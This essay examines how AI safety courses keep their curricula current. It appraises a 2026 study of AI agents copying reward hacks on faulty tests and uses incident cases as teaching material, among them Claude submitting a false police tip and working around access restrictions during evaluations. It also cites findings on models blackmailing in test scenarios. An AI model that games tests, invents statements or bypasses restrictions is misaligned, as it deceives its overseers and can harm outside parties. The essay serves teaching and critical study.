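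Groups that copy BlueDot's courses save a lot of work, but their copies don't change when the originals do. Toronto's group was using its copy of the alignment course in the same autumn that BlueDot planned to launch its new programme, so someone in Toronto would have had to notice the change and decide whether to follow it.

AISafety.com has the simpler problem of keeping its lists of courses, funders, local groups and other resources accurate. Its staff used to correct entries mainly as they heard about changes. They have now added a schedule for checking every entry, and they still make urgent corrections straight away. The checks should catch closed courses and broken links, but they won't show whether a course that is still running teaches outdated material.

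MIT AI Alignment publishes dated versions of its curriculum, so readers can see what changed. The table compares the required readings in four weeks of the 2026 version (*Week 2*, *Week 3*, *Week 4* and *Week 7*) with the whole of *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025).

| Week in 2026 | Required readings | Also required in 2025 | Optional in 2025 | Not on the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
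| Inner alignment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Threat models | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Governance and liability | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

Only four of the 18 readings had been required a year earlier, but little of the change came from new research. The curriculum dates ten of the 13 additions to 2024 or earlier and two to 2025, and gives no date for one, so the organisers could have assigned most of them in spring 2025. The 2025 course had no separate week on threats and combined policy with careers advice. Much of the turnover therefore came from a decision to cover different topics.

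The change looks less drastic if we start from the 2025 readings and check which ones remained in 2026. The first two weeks of the 2025 course, on wrongly specified goals and goals that models learn by mistake, had 11 required readings. In the matching weeks of 2026, two were still required, five had become optional and four were gone. If the constant-decay formula from medicine applied, the share still required (2 of 11) would give a half-life of about five months, and the share still listed at all (7 of 11) would give about 18 months. Neither figure measures how quickly the readings became false, and 11 readings are too few for a reliable estimate.

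One of the two readings that were kept is a 2020 article on "specification gaming", in which AI systems satisfy the literal goal but not the intended one. BlueDot's 2023 unit also included it. The article explains a general problem, so it doesn't depend on which model is newest. The organisers also kept older forecasts as background. All four optional readings from the 2025 week on AI's trajectory, the newest from 2022, were still listed as optional readings in 2026.

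Organisers of an informal course can also make changes during the term. The spring 2025 list includes an unauthorised experiment on Reddit users that became public only in late April that year. Another reading has a note that the organisers were still deciding which sections to assign. A university lecturer with an approved syllabus might find such changes harder to make, although a student preparing in advance might prefer the lecturer's syllabus.

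By summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment had revised its outline again. It renamed the first week. In the topics listed for the week on interpretability, it replaced tests of models' abilities and tendencies and audits of their alignment with evaluation awareness, the detection of deceptive AI, and a technique for putting a model's internal activity into words. That week's learning objectives still mention the older topics. The rest of the outline stayed the same. The group archived the spring version, so former students can still compare it with the current one.

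## Which practices carry over to AI safety teaching

AI safety teachers can easily borrow a practice from medicine or cybersecurity, since they can change a reading list in an afternoon. Whether a practice is worth borrowing depends on what it requires, whether AI safety has that, and what would go wrong if teachers copied it unchanged. The table covers these three points for nine practices.

| Practice | What it needs | What AI safety has | Risk of copying it unchanged | Verdict |
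|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical appraisal | Questions that expose weak studies | Many unreviewed papers, few trials like those in medicine | Students would approve a sound study of an outdated model | Usable with changes |
| Living reviews | Comparable studies and a funded team | Broad reports, but studies of many different models | Averages would mix models that behave differently | Usable with changes |
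| Trainee review of preprints | New papers, trainees and experienced checkers | All of these, though checkers are busy | Mistaken reviews would stay public if nobody checked them | Usable now |
| Comparison of paper versions | An early version and a corrected one | Some journal and conference papers, and companies' change logs | Students would take a company's edits for independent corrections | Usable with changes |
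| Student-written modules with expert checks | Willing students and an expert reader | Both | Modules would go out of date once their authors graduated | Usable now |
| Versioned threat lists | Agreed names for threats, and someone to maintain them | MITRE's ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | Courses would neglect harm that involves no attacker | Usable with changes |
| Incident case studies | Detailed public accounts | Several, mostly by the companies involved | Students would accept a company's view of its own mistake | Usable now |
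| Practitioner advisers | Practitioners with varied views | Many practitioners, often at frontier labs | Employers' priorities would shape the course | Usable with changes |
| Accreditation and recertification | An agreed core and something to withhold | Neither | One group's priorities would become a requirement | Not yet usable |

"Usable now" means that a teacher could start the practice next term, not that anyone has shown it improves learning. The evidence for most of these practices is weak even in medicine and cybersecurity.

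### Appraising an AI safety paper

AI safety students need critical appraisal at least as much as medical students do, because much of what they read has not been peer reviewed. But the questions medical students learn to ask don't fit experiments on AI models. Researchers can easily run the same model thousands of times under each condition, so most of these experiments would pass a check for random assignment. Students who checked only for that would not ask whether the model is still in use.

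| Question about a drug trial | Question about an AI safety paper |
|---|---|
| Were the patients like mine? | Which models did the researchers test, and when? |
| Did they assign treatments at random? | What did they compare the result with, and what else differed? |
| Did the people judging outcomes know who had the treatment? | Who or what graded the models' behaviour, and how accurately? |
| Have other trials found the same? | Has anyone repeated the test on newer models? |

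Students should ask whether famous findings still hold for newer models. Anthropic's researchers found that frontier models would take harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to a later post on the company's alignment blog, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Students assigned only the first paper would get an outdated picture. Assigning both would also raise the question of how far to trust a company's tests of its own models.

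Four questions are few enough for beginners to remember, and they give students somewhere to start. Scheifele and colleagues asked biology students to criticise the results section of a preprint without giving them such a list, and four students found nothing to criticise.

### The questions applied to a paper from 2026

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code for specific tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

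In some experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". After seeing that a cheating submission had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

*Which models did the study use, and when?* The abstract mentions six frontier models and 20,111 agents, but 16,129 of those agents (80%) ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results on large networks, AI reviewers and cheating on new problems all come from that model. The paper appeared in November 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

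The number of agents is also smaller than it looks, because Vaid counts an agent again in every round. Counting each one once gives at most about 12,400. These are repeated runs of a few models on about 20 programming problems, so they are much less varied than 12,400 patients would be. The results also depended heavily on the programming problem. In networks of 256 agents where the honest ones stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem. No agents cheated on the only other problem Vaid tried in the networks, which the abstract doesn't mention.

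Vaid often compared versions of the record that differed in only one feature, which is the paper's main strength. For example, adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This is good evidence that agents respond to the label itself.

The claim that cheating "emerges spontaneously" needs more care. In the first round, before anyone had submitted code that others could copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. However, the teams' instructions also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only four of 68 agents in teams did. Vaid reports this clearly, but a student who read only the headline result could easily blame teamwork instead of the instructions.

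A program flagged suspicious code in the agents' submissions. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing which condition each came from. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. It is also easier to judge whether code passes a faulty test than whether a model meant to deceive someone. It would still be useful to know how often human programmers agreed with the language models' judgments.

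*Has anyone repeated it on newer models?* Vaid repeated the main conditions on other models, but on no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it contained none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. These results don't show that one company's models are generally more honest, because Vaid also cites another team's study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid plans to release the code and data when a journal publishes the article.

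A student could then fairly write that in 2026 several OpenAI models usually copied a teammate's cheat on programming problems if the record showed that the system had accepted it. This claim will still be true in five years, though it is less exciting than the paper's title.

### Students who repeat experiments and write the notes

AI safety students can often go further than the immunology trainees who reviewed COVID-19 preprints, because they can rerun a paper's experiments. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate AI safety course led by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, describes how students were admitted and what they did in the course.

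Of the 274 people who filled in an interest form, about 65 to 70 took the course. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. For the midterm, students recreated one of five papers and changed something, such as the prompts, the dataset or the model. Changing the model directly tests whether a result still holds. The course covered up to about $50 per group for the midterm projects and $500 for each final project, although most students spent much less.

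The head teaching assistant argues that universities are well placed to do this kind of checking, because many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked." A class that repeats the experiments in such a paper may find out when the method fails.

In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), the 35 students who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. But these students had passed an entry assignment and wanted to be there, and the evaluation measured their satisfaction rather than what they had learned. They wanted teachers to announce the final projects and grading criteria earlier, and to allow more time for questioning guest speakers and contested claims. The head teaching assistant reports spending a great deal of time on the course and doubts it would have gone as well with undergraduates.

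AI agents may already have made the assignment less effective. In 2025, students had to change the original experiment, so they couldn't simply run a coding agent on existing code. If METR's trend has held since then, agents can now complete tasks about ten times as long. Harvard's students had to meet a teaching assistant to discuss their final projects, and a similar meeting at the end could show whether they understood their results.

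Harvard's students also wrote some of the course's public material. Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote the first in a series of weekly posts about the lectures, and Barak (2026) published student notes again that autumn, including on a lecture by the AI researcher John Schulman about reward hacking. If each class writes new notes for every lecture, the notes are no more than a year old when the next class arrives, and later readers can see from the dates how old the notes are. An expert should still check them, since students can misunderstand a lecture and publish the mistake.

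For most lectures, a group also presented a small experiment of its own. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak listed these experiments among the things that were working well. However, they were optional and ungraded, and the head teaching assistant thought they took a lot of work and needed clearer guidance. A course that copies the idea should give students credit for the experiments.

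Comparing two versions of a paper is harder to carry over, because many AI safety papers never go to a journal and so never get an expert's corrections. Change logs are a partial substitute. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and listed several corrections three days later. In one, it explained that testers had attacked a key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system.

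Biology students rarely noticed conclusions that went beyond the evidence, so this is a good passage for practice. A teacher with a copy of the original could ask students what the tests supported, then show them the correction. Students may assume the log lists every error, but Anthropic chose what to correct, and the passages it didn't change could still be wrong.

### Keeping a reading list current

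A full living review would suit few AI safety questions at present. Medical reviewers can pool trials of aspirin because aspirin stays the same, but AI models differ from one another. Vaid found cheating rates of 96%, 86% and 58% in three OpenAI models that saw one accepted cheat, and 0% in Claude Opus 5.5. If these results were pooled, readers would see only an average of 60%, and not that one model nearly always cheated while another never did. A review could instead list results by model and date.

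Teachers can adopt the habits behind living reviews more easily. They can put the date of the last search on a reading list, decide in advance what would justify a change, keep old versions, and tell readers when they stop updating the list. They also need to know how much work this will take.

Suppose a course has 60 readings and the teacher revises the list after six months. If readings fail at a constant rate, the half-life formula gives

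Replacements = 60 × (1 − 0.5^(0.5/h))

where h is the half-life in years. With the 5.5 years that Shojania's team found for medical reviews, the teacher would replace about 4 readings. With a half-life of one year, it would be about 18.

Both half-lives are assumptions, because nobody has measured one for AI safety readings. The teacher must also check the readings that turn out to be fine. If each check takes 15 minutes and each replacement takes three hours, including new discussion questions, the work comes to

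5.5-year half-life: 60 × 0.25 + 4 × 3 = 27 hours

One-year half-life: 60 × 0.25 + 18 × 3 = 69 hours

That is either about one hour a week or just under three. A paid lecturer could fit in either, but 69 hours is a lot to ask of a student volunteer with exams.

Some readings also go out of date much faster than others, which an average half-life doesn't show. Suppose 40 of the readings explain general ideas and have a half-life of 5.5 years, while the other 20 report what particular models can do and have a half-life of six months. In six months, the teacher would replace about two of the general readings and ten of the others. It would make sense to check the readings about particular models every term and the general ones once a year. A course could also use fewer readings about particular models. Readings won't go out of date at an even pace, because one new model can make several obsolete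 in the same week.

Adding readings without removing any also has a drawback. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that BlueDot Impact added a session to its alignment course. Attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, which Jones thinks may have been due to the extra week. But the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%, and the share of submitted projects that BlueDot rated high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. The figures compare different groups of participants, so the changes to the course may not explain the differences.

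### Measuring the real half-life

To measure the half-life instead of assuming it, a teacher can write down each reading's main claim when adding it to the list. Every six months, two people who know the field but not the reading's date decide whether the claim still holds, is true only of older models, or is false. They also estimate when it stopped being true, which avoids the dating problem in Poynard's first study. If the teacher drops a reading for another reason, such as length, it doesn't count as a failure and leaves the calculation that day, as recent papers did in Poynard's survival analysis.

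If 9 of the 60 readings fail in the first six months, 85% survive, and the half-life is

h = 0.5 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.85) ≈ 2.1 years

With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that half-life runs from about 1.1 to 4.1 years. Several courses would have to combine their records to get a useful figure. Teachers could get a first estimate sooner by checking whether the claims in old reading lists still hold, such as the lists in MIT AI Alignment's archive.

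Teachers should count claims that are true only of older models separately from false ones. A reading with such outdated claims can stay on the list as history if the teacher adds a newer result beside it, which takes less time than replacing the reading.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four types of unintended behaviour by its Claude models: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) covers the form submission in enough detail for a class of about an hour.

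The teacher can start with the instructions Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Students then spend five minutes listing what could still go wrong.

The teacher then reveals that one of the pages came from the Philadelphia police's site on unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude filled in a form saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Students can debate why this happened. Anthropic pointed out that Claude's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, which suggests that the developers failed to specify what they wanted. But a person with the same instructions would know not to invent a witness statement, so the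 missing rule can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Students can next discuss what kind of alert might have caught the tip in July, and whether Anthropic had a good reason to wait nine days before telling the police.

They can also apply least privilege by asking whether the model needed the live internet. Saved copies of web pages would have prevented the false tip but made the exercise less realistic. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

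Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal. The police account supports this for the false tip, which went to spam and never reached a homicide detective. But the police didn't explain why it went to spam, and with a different filter an investigator might have spent time on it. Students should therefore judge the model's behaviour separately from the damage it did.

Students should also look for what the company left out. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail as a result. For most of its cases, outsiders have no second account like the police statement to compare with Anthropic's. A class could write questions for Anthropic, such as how many other forms Claude submitted during the same work.

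A case study of a recent incident needs a date because the facts can change. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some, and that Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A handout from early August would give the wrong number of incidents, but its lesson about checking a test's internet connection would be the same.

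### Naming threats and choosing advisers

A shared threat list would also help students compare companies' reports. Anthropic's four categories have no reference numbers, and another company could divide the same behaviour differently. A student who wanted to know whether OpenAI's agents had done the same things would have to read every report and guess which descriptions matched.

ATLAS has reference numbers, and teachers can already use it in sessions on attacks against AI systems. But the false police tip involved no attacker. Until there is an agreed list for such cases, a teacher can keep a short one for the course, numbering each type of behaviour and dating each version. Students could sort new incidents into the list and propose changes when something doesn't fit. The main danger is that they will start to treat a classroom tool as an established classification.

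Practitioners can tell a teacher about a new problem before it appears on any list. Harvard's students frequently named guest lectures as a highlight. The head teaching assistant also collected project ideas from other researchers, and about five final projects came from those ideas.

However, many practitioners work for the companies whose models students need to judge. One commenter on the head teaching assistant's article worried that the course's closeness to OpenAI would lead it to neglect the danger of AI that improves itself. Another replied that such ties are acceptable if the instructor makes clear that working with a leading AI company is controversial. That seems right, but it is a lot to expect of one instructor. A course could also invite advisers from government and universities, along with critics of the industry, and publish each adviser's employer. BlueDot interviewed more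 than 50 experts but still drew on one community, so the range of advisers' views matters more than their number.

### Should AI safety have a credential?

A credential would give employers a quick way to compare applicants. If it expired, it would also give holders a reason to keep learning and teachers a reason to update their courses. Supporters could design it without settling which risk is greatest, by testing skills that most researchers value, such as appraising a paper or reproducing a result, and leaving disputed questions out of the marking.

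Kaza and colleagues describe a precedent in which American colleges got standards for teaching AI and cybersecurity in under five months. The standards are divided into units that a college can combine into smaller credentials. An AI safety credential could begin the same way, with one unit on testing models and another on governance.

But those standards could require colleges to link their teaching to recognised jobs, and the US Defense Department's list alone has 54 work roles, 11 in data and AI. The people BlueDot hopes to train include treaty negotiators, chip security experts, biosecurity experts and researchers who study how models work internally. An exam that suited all of them would probably be too general for employers to learn much from the results.

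An exam would also go out of date. If questions about current models had a half-life of one year, an eighth of them would still be valid at the end of a three-year certification cycle like ISC2's. An exam on lasting ideas would avoid that problem, but passing it wouldn't show that someone was up to date, and showing that is the main reason to make a certificate expire.

Medical boards have compared doctors' test scores with how they treat patients, but haven't shown that repeated testing improves care. An AI safety board would struggle to make even that comparison, because nobody can count the catastrophes a well-trained researcher prevented. It would have to rely on judgement to decide what to reward, so it could end up favouring frontier labs' priorities, as a published core might.

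At present, these objections are stronger than the case for a general credential. They would be weaker if a government required frontier models to be inspected by qualified people. The job would then be specific enough to test for, and the government could bar unqualified people from it. The government would still need to review the exam much more often than every three years.

In the meantime, a course can give students a dated record of what they did. The record could show, for example, that in autumn 2026 a student reproduced a 2025 result on a newer model and answered questions about it without AI help. Harvard already publishes its students' papers and posters, partly so that students can show them to employers. Reading a paper takes an employer longer than checking for a certificate, but the employer can see which model the student tested and judge whether the work is still relevant.
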